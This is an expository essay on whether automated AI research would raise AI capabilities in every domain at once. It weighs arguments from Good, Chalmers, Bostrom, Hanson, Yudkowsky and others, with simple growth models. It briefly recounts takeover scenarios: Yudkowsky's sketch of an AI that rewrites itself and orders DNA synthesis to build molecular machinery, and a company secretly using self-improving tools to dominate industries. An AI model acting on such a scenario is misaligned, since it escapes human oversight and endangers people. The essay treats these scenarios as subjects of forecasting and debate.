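# Intelligence explosion and uneven progress: whether AI capability gains spread to every domain at once

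## What the claim says and what it assumes

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems design better AI systems. The idea dates from the early 1960s. It has become a practical question because the leading AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) describes an acceleration that would compress years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

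Many accounts also rest on an assumption, often unstated, that the process would raise ability in every domain together (the all-domains assumption). A domain is a family of tasks that draw on similar skills, such as mathematics, computer use or household robotics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One, at a leading AI company, said that recursive self-improvement, the usual name for AI improving AI, "improves all capabilities across the board". Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues against the step from automated AI research to general superhuman ability, but calls it "almost the default story of AI progress".

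If capability gains spread to every domain at once, a company that automates its own research will soon have systems that outdo people at drug design and persuasion as well. If they don't, AI could become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general. Chan and colleagues note that this would give society more time to respond.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Field and colleagues counted xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the five companies at the frontier. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks a model completes. Transfer is improvement in one domain that comes from training or progress in another.

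Jaggedness is how far an AI system's strengths and weaknesses depart from the pattern usual in people. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Researchers had already described a "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the experiment found that AI raised performance on some realistic tasks and lowered it on others that looked similar. Much of the writing on jaggedness concerns small differences between tasks, such as a change of phrasing that can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The all-domains assumption concerns differences between whole fields, and a model's failure on one wording of an algebra problem is little evidence about whether algebra and nursing will improve together.

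### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would in turn design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought this would unquestionably happen. He also thought that if anyone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent.

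The step from "better at all intellectual work" to "better at designing machines" follows trivially, because "all" includes design. Good put this breadth into his definition of the machine. He never argued that skill at designing machines spreads to other kinds of work, and he didn't need to, since his machine could already do all of them.

The present scenario reverses Good's order. AI companies aim first at coding and AI research, and expect other abilities to follow. Good started with a machine skilled at everything, which must therefore be skilled at design, but skill at design does not by itself imply skill at everything else. Applying Good's conclusion to an automated AI researcher treats his premise of general ability as a result, and that result needs a separate argument.

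Good's argument has a later gap too, because a machine that can design a better machine might manage only a slightly better one, at growing expense. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of economic models to show that Good's explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if an input that AI cannot supply holds up the process.

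### Four claims that travel together

Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, blame a lot of confusion on the term "recursive self-improvement". Some writers use it for any feedback from AI to AI development, some for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and some for development without people. Behind an argument for an all-round explosion there are at least these claims:

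- AI can improve AI.
- Past some threshold the improvement sustains itself, with no growth in human effort or computing power from outside.
- What improves is one underlying ability.
- Gains in that ability reach every domain.

Few people now doubt that AI can improve AI. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) assumes that some version of this feedback loop already operates. Anthropic reports, in figures cited by Chan and colleagues, that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

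One can accept that the feedback exists but deny that it is strong enough for the improvement to sustain itself. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. A rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the best-known statement of the idea that there is one underlying ability, defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". This is a different claim from saying that gains will reach every domain, and either could be true without the other. Even if there is one underlying ability, its gains could fail to reach surgery because the system has never had an operating theatre to practise in. Gains could also reach every domain without a common ability,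 if automated researchers built a specialised system for each one.

Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI improvement can sustain itself even if the unity and the reach both fail. A measure of progress in one area can rise without bound while a broader measure that covers more areas levels off, because the problems in the narrow area run out. Ord's example of a narrow measure is computational efficiency. An AI system with unlimited effective computing power would solve many problems, but much recent progress has relied on verifiable rewards, which are training signals that a program can check automatically, such as a correct answer or working code. Where no such check exists, performance may plateau however much computing power there is.

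The point has some bite, because several of the mathematical models in this field track efficiency and leave intelligence out. Ord remarks that what explodes in them is really the quantity of AI labour. A million copies of a researcher who cannot tell a good novel from a bad one still cannot tell. (He regards such models as a lower bound, since AI systems could also put their effort into becoming more intelligent.)

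Defenders of the all-domains assumption can reasonably reply that AI research is itself a broad activity. One participant in the interviews by Field and colleagues suggested watching the "spikiness" of models, meaning their unevenness across domains. On this view, an uneven system gets stuck wherever it lacks competence, so a self-sustaining loop would need fairly uniform ability, and sustained improvement and breadth would arrive together. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder. This ties breadth to the loop more closely than Ord's two measures suggest, but only for skills that AI research requires, such as judgement, planning and statistics. The argument doesn't extend to lifting a patient or knowing what voters in a given town want.

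### The reinvestment multiplier

In the simplest case, whether a process sustains itself or peters out depends on a single number, the reinvestment multiplier k. It is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. Yudkowsky borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces through fission.

Suppose researchers make an initial gain of 1. The improved system contributes a further gain of k, that gain contributes k × k, and so on. The total is 1 + k + k² + k³ and onward, which for any k below 1 settles at 1 ÷ (1 − k). With k at 0.5 the initial gain of 1 adds up to 2. With k at 0.9 it adds up to 10. At 1 or above the total never settles. Counting the initial gain as round one:

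| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | no limit |

Yudkowsky calls the process a "fizzle" if k is below 1, a "combustion" if k is slightly above 1, and an intelligence explosion if k is far above 1 and returns come quickly.

The table shows the number of rounds but not how long each one takes. The first nuclear pile, in Chicago in December 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a small share of its neutrons came late. If prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, a round may include a training run of three months or more. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can shrink towards zero. If they can't, their length would limit the speed of even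 a strong feedback loop.

k also need not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If these are already 50% efficient, AI can at most double their efficiency, so a feedback loop that relies on such gains speeds up progress briefly and then stalls.

So far k has been one number for the whole system, but it could differ between domains. An AI agent can change a training method, run it and soon see whether it helped. Progress in biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the physical world, as Chan and colleagues point out. k could plausibly be 1.1 for AI research and 0.5 for laboratory biology. If the two had no effect on each other, fifty rounds would take research ability to 1,164 and biology to 2.

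They do affect each other, of course, and here the all-domains assumption gets its real support. Say that every unit of gain in research ability also adds half a unit to biology. Then biology grows without limit as well, pulled along by research, even if gains in biology feed nothing back. For biology to stay behind for good, the pull has to weaken. Suppose it halves each round: half a unit of biology per unit of research in round one, a quarter in round two, and so on. Research still grows without limit at k = 1.1, and the total gain that biology ever receives from it is about 1.1. (The numbers are invented; the behaviour is general.)

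Cunningham and colleagues derive the same result formally. They split AI ability into a narrow part, which helps to improve algorithms, and a broad part, which matters for the wider economy. Let *a* be the percentage by which the pace of algorithmic improvement rises when existing algorithms are 1% more efficient, *b* the percentage by which it rises when narrow ability is 1% higher, and *c* the percentage by which narrow ability rises when algorithms are 1% more efficient. Algorithmic progress accelerates on its own if

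*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Broad ability does not appear in the condition at all. For broad ability to accelerate too, the requirement is

*a* + *b* × *c* + *s* > 1,

where *s* is the percentage change in the pull from algorithms to broad ability for each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. If the pull fades, *s* is negative. With *a* + *b* × *c* at 1.2 and *s* at −0.5, algorithms accelerate and broad ability does not, though it may go on rising more slowly. (This test is stricter than k above 1, since it demands that the growth rate itself go up.) The authors admit that the clean cut between narrow and broad is a strong simplification. The narrow part would plausibly take in much of mathematics and most coding, and its effects on the economy would be real, if "exceptionally jagged".

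### Three ways it could go

In a joint rise, all abilities go up together. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecasting scenario, describes such a rise. As Reed quotes it, full automation of coding leads within a year to systems far better than the best people at every cognitive task. In Yudkowsky's 2013 sketch, an AI rewrites its own software until it can solve protein structure prediction, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machinery. In the sketch, general improvement is enough for the AI to do this without a training programme in biochemistry.

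Under delayed catch-up, some abilities improve first and are later used to improve the rest. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that AI research ability will climb very fast inside a data centre, while skill at tasks spread across the wider economy may lag well behind. The automated researchers would then develop a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does, and companies would apply it to everything else. If a thousand people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job. Its guess is that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the intelligence explosion.

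If the limits last, some abilities advance quickly while the rest improve only at the ordinary pace. Reed argues that neither people nor machines get good at most things without practice, and that for most things the practice data does not exist. The internet contains a huge amount of actual code, but for most other work it contains descriptions and advice rather than the work itself. He therefore believes that a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers would not work out how to run a large company. He thinks the limits will last until companies use AI throughout the economy and collect what it learns there, which is slow and expensive.

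Forethought and Reed agree that a trained network transfers poorly, so one that has learned chess is no use at Go. But Forethought argues that learning *methods* transfer well. The method behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing system, mastered both games, and the Transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Reed doubts that AI researchers could recognise a good general learning method without a real and varied set of problems to try it on. AlphaZero is weak evidence against that doubt, since chess and Go both have exact rules and an undisputed winner. The Transformer is a better example, though each new use still required its own kind of data. Much therefore depends on how soon outsiders hand over such data, and Forethought concedes that many firms may refuse.

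### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence for the all-domains assumption would be a model improving in domains it was not trained on. For example, a model trained only on mathematics and code might also get better at drafting contracts or steering a robot arm. It would also be strong evidence if AI research sped up and progress in distant domains accelerated soon afterwards, without new data for each. If automated researchers found a learning method on digital tasks that also reduced the practice a machine needs in a hospital ward, that would support delayed catch-up in particular.

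The assumption would be wrong if AI research and mathematics accelerated while other domains kept their old pace, or if gains came only where practice data and automatic checks are plentiful. Reed points to Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. By the company's own description, one engineer spends a week on an environment to repair one observed failure in a frontier model. If each new skill continues to take a week of someone's time, developers will broaden AI's abilities one domain at a time.

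Scores that rise together across domains are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, because a company that spends more on every domain at once will see gains in all of them even without transfer. Uneven scores don't refute the claim that gains spread, because scores will be uneven at first if some domains catch up later. Gaps that close once research has accelerated would indicate delayed catch-up rather than lasting limits.

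Comparisons of speed also depend on the scale. Ord observes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, which is equivalent to exponential improvement in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, a system's average time between mistakes can rise towards infinity as its share of correct answers rises to 100%. Progress may therefore look explosive in one domain and slow in another because of the choice of units. Even a real explosion on a benchmark might mean only that the system now does that kind of task without error.

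## Arguments that intelligence is one ability, and arguments that it is many

If intelligence is one ability, an AI system that improves it gets better at everything that depends on it. But if intelligence is a large collection of skills, someone has to improve each one, and some could lag for decades. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about this in blog posts in late 2008, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.) Philosophers have since debated some of the same questions more formally.

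### A definition in three steps

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. The chess computer Deep Blue steered the board towards positions in which it had won, while Garry Kasparov steered it towards positions in which he had. "Cross-domain" means doing this in many fields. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The engineer is also more efficient than natural selection, which works across domains but needs far more time and many more trials.

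A bee can build a hive but can't apply that ability to dams, while a human engineer can design both. If AI research could strengthen in a machine whatever gives the engineer this range, the machine might improve in every field at once. The example shows that people have a broad ability, but not that the breadth comes from one mechanism, or that a stronger version would help as much with hospital work as with building dams.

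Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks, which is close to Yudkowsky's definition. But a system that scores 10 in each of ten domains could double its average either by reaching 110 in mathematics alone or by reaching 20 in all ten. Hanson and Yudkowsky could therefore agree on the definition and still disagree about which of these an intelligence explosion would look like.

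Yudkowsky warns that he devised his definition of intelligence for other purposes and that it may not suit reasoning about an intelligence explosion. He says the definition is part of his theory and that people can pose the question without it. He compares this to early scientists asking why fire is hot. Anyone who begins by defining fire as the release of phlogiston has already assumed an answer. He prefers to point at "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains", which can play chess, price bonds and invent guns.

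### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues for an intelligence explosion from three premises. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, will follow soon afterwards. The third is that AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, will follow soon after that. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning without disasters, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

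Chalmers's argument that AI will lead to AI+ relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into software may not be either, because past a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer.

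Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it holds, a 10% gain in one generation leads to another 10% gain in the next. If gains instead shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers finds the thesis plausible. He suggests that Alan Turing's design ability was not far above the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

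The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. He also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. If so, design is partly a separate skill, and a machine could be very good at it without being generally intelligent.

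Chalmers answers this with another version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires a capacity *G* that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a capacity *H* that people care about, such as a specific kind of reasoning. Suppose people can build a system with δ times their own level of *G*, where δ is greater than 1. If the ability to build systems with *G* rises at least in proportion to *G*, that system can build another with at least δ times its own level. After *n* generations, *G* has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations.

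*H* will explode too only if *G* "loosely tracks" it, meaning that for any level of *H*, some level of *G* guarantees it. If a hundredfold rise in *H* needs a thousandfold rise in *G*, then at the same δ the rise in *H* takes 73 generations.

Loose tracking allows very long delays. If *H* starts at 1 and gains one point each time *G* grows tenfold, *H* takes 218 generations to reach 10. *G* has grown a billionfold by then, but the condition still holds. The condition fails if *H* has a limit that no increase in *G* can raise. For example, if better programming can improve a surgical robot only as far as the available recordings of operations allow, an explosion in programming ability won't produce one in surgery.

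In these terms, the all-domains assumption is that a self-amplifying capacity tracks every other capacity without long delays. Chalmers never claims this. He calls how much correlation to expect "a substantive open question" and points out that abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines. He suspects only that enough capacities will correlate to make any explosion interesting.

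He notes that the link is easier to establish if *G* need not go together with *H* itself, only with the ability to *create* systems that have *H*. A brilliant programmer who cannot perform surgery might still build a machine that can. Forethought's prediction of delayed catch-up has the same form.

But the builder may know how to train a surgical system and have no operations to train it on. Chalmers could say that this builder lacks the capacity to create the system, or that the builder has the capacity but has met a defeater, since he counts resource shortages as defeaters. He admits in a footnote that the line between the two is blurry. On the second reading, his conclusion that *H* explodes "absent defeaters" could be true even if robot surgeons made no progress for twenty years.

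### Bostrom's single quantity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known book-length case in *Superintelligence* (2014). As Thorstad sets it out, Bostrom's model is one equation:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If optimisation power grows in proportion to the system's intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance stays constant, *I* grows exponentially. Bostrom supposes instead that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. *I* then increases at a rate proportional to *I*² and becomes infinite in a finite time. With his numbers, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher by 17.9 months and is infinite at 18 months.

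Bostrom bases the falling recalcitrance on the history of computing, in which he supposes that capacity doubled every 18 months or so under roughly constant effort. Thorstad denies that the effort was constant. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace only by putting in far more labour and capital. He also denies that intelligence doubled along with the hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. (For chess and Go, that partly reflects Ord's point about the Elo scale.)

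Bostrom's equation uses one variable, *I*, for both skill at improving AI and everything else the system can do, so it cannot describe an uneven explosion. Bostrom comes closest to justifying this when he suggests that domain-general reasoning may come to dominate how AI systems work, and that they could then apply it to their own design. Thorstad says that this merely restates the hope it should support. The idea has more evidence behind it now than in 2014, since Anthropic's models already complete a good part of the company's research work with little supervision. But that evidence is only about research, and a system could reason well about AI experiments without being much help with nursing.

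Thorstad grants general intelligence for the sake of argument and disputes only the claims about its growth. But one of his reasons, that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, implies that progress would be uneven even if intelligence were a single ability. Regulators in the United States approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Because ideas have become harder to find in some fields than in others, the same improvement in a researcher, human or artificial, could advance a young field a great deal but a mature one very little.

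### Soares's attractor

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), gives a reason to expect abilities to rise together. He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, as all sums about apples rest on the laws of arithmetic. He therefore calls general skill an "attractor well", which a system will slide into from many starting points if training pushes it far enough. He predicts that some team will build an AI that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology without explicit training for its most skilled feats, much as people reached the Moon although evolution never selected for rocket engineering.

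Soares says he is not talking about recursive self-improvement, which he regards as one possible route among others. If he is right, ordinary training would make AI good at most things, and any later explosion would start from that broad ability.

The arithmetic example also suggests where Soares's argument is weak. You can use arithmetic to share out apples only once you know how many there are. Planning, checking assumptions and weighing evidence help in almost any field, and training in one field plausibly improves them in all the others. But someone still has to find out how much tension a stitch can take, or what a particular ministry will agree to. The argument is therefore strongest for fields where most of the difficulty lies in the reasoning, which is true of mathematics but probably not of nursing.

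Even if two abilities share an underlying structure, gains in one may do little for the other in practice. The first commenter on the post questions whether good scientific reasoning and the coherent pursuit of goals should arrive together, even if they are fundamentally the same thing. Matter and energy are also fundamentally the same thing, but someone who predicted before the industrial revolution that superhuman amounts of energy would soon give people superhuman amounts of matter would have been wrong, because it takes an enormous amount of energy to make a little matter. The same doubt applies to any two abilities. Skill at proofs could in principle carry over to negotiation, but so inefficiently that even a large gain in the first would barely improve the second.

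### Hanson's many modules

In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), Hanson imagines a person who discovers a grand theory of "betterness", uses it to improve her health, her jokes, her business and the theory itself, and ends up owning the world. Nobody fears this, because "better" covers countless things with no common mechanism. Hanson thinks "intelligent" is nearly the same sort of word. A broadly intelligent thing has many useful capabilities, and there is generally no easy or fast way to improve them all.

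Hanson thinks that the brain is full of well-honed modules, that programmers slowly build up libraries of modules in software, and that a system with a wide range of abilities probably needs thousands of good ones. If so, there is no single place to improve intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that academics like to reduce their subjects to simple essences, but that organisms and industrial economies advance through lots of little things. He expects the same of intelligence. He added that even insects solve many small, messy problems that AI researchers at the time could not have solved even if they had tried.

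Hanson also observes in *The Age of Em* (extract reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*) that in sixty years of AI research, a system's overall architecture had made only a modest difference to how well it worked. He adds that people are bad at most mental tasks that were irrelevant to their ancestors, which suggests that Yudkowsky's engineer is less general than she appears. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that people can learn new fields, as bees cannot. People can also build tools for the tasks they are bad at, such as calculators for multiplying twenty-digit numbers, which is a small example of Chalmers's point about creating systems with abilities that the creator lacks.

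Hanson's comparison with betterness goes too far, because all of a person's mental skills depend on one brain, while a better cup of tea and a better car have no cause in common. He also allows an important exception. If something holds back many capacities, removing it can raise them all at once, as when a drugged person who can hardly think recovers as the drug wears off. Beyond such artificial restrictions, he believes, theories that improve a wide range of abilities are very rare.

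### Whether a general learning method is the one place to improve

The learning method is the obvious candidate for a single place to improve. Hanson described software modules that programmers wrote one at a time. In a large language model, one training process produces the ability to translate, write code and summarise a contract, so whoever finds a way to extract more skill from the same data can improve all of these together. Chalmers had this in mind when he called machine learning extendible.

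This answers part of Hanson's objection. He was wrong if he meant that broad ability could come only from thousands of separate engineering efforts. But a general method can still produce a collection of separate skills, each dependent on data for that skill. Hanson also expected that a project much better at learning would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. The engineers at Mechanize, who fix models' failures one at a time, are doing roughly the work he predicted.

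His exception suggests a more precise way to frame the disagreement, as a question of whether today's systems have a limitation that, like the drug, holds them back in every domain. They may well have one, since they need far more examples than people do. If automated researchers fixed that, every domain that is short of data would benefit, and Forethought's prediction depends on such a fix. But a limitation can be removed only once. For all abilities to keep rising together, researchers would have to find one shared limitation after another, or one that can be eased gradually, as a shortage of computing power can.

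The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence is always tied to a particular environment, so there is no separate general ability that could improve without limit. His 2019 definition fits better with the idea of a single ability. As Thorstad reports, Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. By this definition, a better learning method would make a system more intelligent. But Chollet measures efficiency over a specified range of tasks, and a system could be efficient at learning visual puzzles but not bedside manner.

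### Two objections that people run together

Hanson objects both to the idea of a single improvable ability and to the idea that one small project could outpace the rest of the world. He often makes these objections together, but they are separate, and one could be right even if the other is wrong.

Hanson opened the 2008 debate by arguing against the idea that a lone project could overtake everyone else. He imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools and emerges when it can dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in San Francisco. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and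 never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He attributed much of the difference between human brains, which did take over, and Engelbart's team to "recursivity", the speed at which an improver's output becomes an input to further improvement. A mouse makes a programmer somewhat faster, but it doesn't give her a better brain for inventing the next tool. This claim is about the reinvestment multiplier, and it could be true whether intelligence is one ability or many.

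Whether one project pulls ahead depends on more than whether intelligence is one ability or many. If intelligence is one ability, but staff and papers move so freely that every company finds each improvement in the same month, all abilities rise together and no project wins. A company that owned nearly all the chips could pull far ahead of everyone, one skill at a time, even if intelligence were a thousand separate skills. Hanson's list of what decides the size of a winner's lead includes unequal resources, leaks of information and shared standards, none of which depends on what intelligence is.

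A lead can be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, which Hanson calls "lumpy" design. If a single insight into AI architecture mattered more than everything else combined, one team could find it and win, and intelligence could also be improved in one place. This is probably why people treat the two objections as one.

The development of large language models fits Hanson's view that a lone project is unlikely to pull far ahead, since several companies share the frontier and all of them build on the same published ideas. It fits less well with his view that intelligence is many abilities, because one type of network with one style of training now covers a range of tasks that he expected to need thousands of separately built modules. Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. The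 Transformer looks like such an innovation. A defender of Hanson could answer that it needed vast amounts of text, better chips and years of small refinements before it was very useful, and it is hard to separate those contributions.

### Whether research is itself a bundle of skills

An intelligence explosion needs AI that is good at AI research, and AI research may not be a single skill either. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, the engineer Eric Drexler described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". He expected AI developers to automate the tasks one after another until AI development was largely automated.

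Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as a growing set of services, each performing some kind of task, rather than as one mind that pursues goals, which is the usual picture. Shah's 2019 summary of the report gives translation and medical diagnosis as examples, and explains that on this view an intelligence explosion could happen before anyone had built a single general agent.

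Drexler therefore agrees with Hanson about what AI products look like, but he expects them to cover everything. In his scheme, the process that develops new services is general. He is in effect saying that automated service development *is* general intelligence, which is very close to Chalmers's idea that the ability to create systems with a skill can stand in for the skill. Intelligence could therefore consist of many abilities and the all-domains assumption could still come true, with timing that depends on how long each service takes to develop. An automated laboratory might finish a translation service in a week but wait years for the patient outcomes that show whether a diagnostic service works.

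If research requires many separate abilities, the ones that are hardest to automate limit how fast it can go. When nine-tenths of a process can be made arbitrarily fast and the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad uses this point to argue against rapid self-improvement. The slow tenth might be thinking of good experiments rather than running them. But a system that could do every part of research would have to program, plan, write, do statistics and judge other people's results, so it would immediately be useful in most offices.

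In the extract that Muehlhauser reproduced, Hanson also claims that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other tasks. He means this as an argument against an explosion, since research would then offer no special leverage. But the claim suggests that any gains would spread widely. If intelligence helps a manager or a lawyer about as much as it helps a scientist, improvements should appear in their work too.

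### What remains to be measured

An AI that improves itself won't necessarily improve at everything, which is why Chalmers needs a separate premise to get from *G* to *H*. Even if intelligence has many parts, they may all improve together. How strongly abilities are linked is an empirical question that argument alone can't settle. Besides evidence of transfer, it would help to know which other abilities improve at the same time, improve later or stall when AI systems get better at programming, and how much of AI research still depends on people once machines do the coding.

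Even good evidence would be limited, because loose tracking is a claim about arbitrarily high levels of ability, and we can observe only the levels that systems have reached so far. Programming and legal drafting might improve together for ten years and then diverge, once AI had learned everything about drafting that it could from published contracts.

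## Human evolution and history as evidence on returns to intelligence

No one has observed a mind well above the human level, so there is no direct evidence of how hard each further improvement would be or whether all abilities would improve together. The closest case is the evolution of human intelligence beyond that of other apes. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor some six million years ago, and humans have since developed the technology to reach the Moon, while chimpanzees still crack nuts with stones. Writers on AI cite this history as evidence that intelligence does not get steeply harder to improve, and sometimes as evidence that greater intelligence helps in every domain. The first claim has better support than the second, but the evidence for neither is strong.

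### The hominid record

Yudkowsky makes the most detailed case, starting with the hominids, the branch of apes that led to modern people. About 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ape that walked upright, and the early human *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement in the brain had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second period should have been much longer than the first.

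Fossil species are arbitrary milestones, and nobody knows how much more intelligent *Homo erectus* was than its ancestors. Yudkowsky admits that this is hard to quantify, so he relies on a rough impression from brain sizes, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, which matters for speech. All of these seem to have changed at a steady or slightly rising rate.

His next step is to "fold in" the curve. Natural selection improved hominid brains from outside, and a cleverer hominid did not make selection work any better. But when an AI system redesigns itself, each gain adds to the effort behind the next. How much this matters depends on how quickly further gains become expensive. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1, and one unit of effort has gone into it so far:

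| Effort in each round | Cost of further intelligence | Intelligence after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, from outside | One unit of effort per unit | 11 |
| Equal to the system's own intelligence | One unit of effort per unit | 1,024 |
| Equal to the system's own intelligence | Ten times the total effort for each further unit | 2.3 |

When the difficulty rises more steeply, the system needs nearly 300 rounds to reach an intelligence of 4, though these numbers are invented. Yudkowsky's argument needs the fossil record to rule out difficulty that rises like this. He argues that if steady selection brought steady gains in intelligence, a mind that improves itself under the same difficulty should improve faster and faster.

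The argument also assumes that the slope is similar for engineers and natural selection. Yudkowsky thinks engineers have it easier because they can plan several changes ahead. Natural selection has hardly ever produced a freely turning wheel, for example, because a wheel has few useful intermediate forms. But engineers' advantage over evolution might be large for the early steps and slight for the later ones. As an example, he imagines AI taking eighty years to reach the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to match modern people. This would astonish him, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture, and anyone who could build that much should be able to build the rest.

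If it happened anyway, he says, he would conclude that developers had matched *Homo erectus* by methods unlike those of its brain, as chess programs match people at chess. That possibility now looks important, because developers had language models that wrote fluent essays before they had robots that could reliably clear a table. AI is acquiring abilities in a different order than animals did, so the time between stages in the fossil record is a poor guide to the time between AI milestones.

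### Bottleneck or breakthrough

Yudkowsky uses this curve to make a prediction he calls "bottleneck or breakthrough". A mind that works on itself without outside help will get stuck if it can make only small improvements, and will take off if it can make large ones. Minds in between would improve slowly but steadily, but he expects this range to be narrow and any mind in it to be moving towards takeoff.

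In 2013 Yudkowsky could say that every existing AI system was stuck. AI now does about a quarter of Anthropic's research work with little supervision, which is somewhere between a standstill and a takeoff. This doesn't refute his prediction, because the models have a great deal of outside help, but that help may make the middle range much wider than he expected. The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that people can fill in for whatever an AI system lacks, while an animal in the wild has to be competent all round to survive. An AI with very uneven abilities could therefore speed up research for years before it could do the work without people.

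### What larger brains bought

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. Selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so if size alone had been enough, human intelligence would probably have evolved much faster. The brain also grew only fourfold, which counts against the view that steady gains in intelligence always need exponentially more computing.

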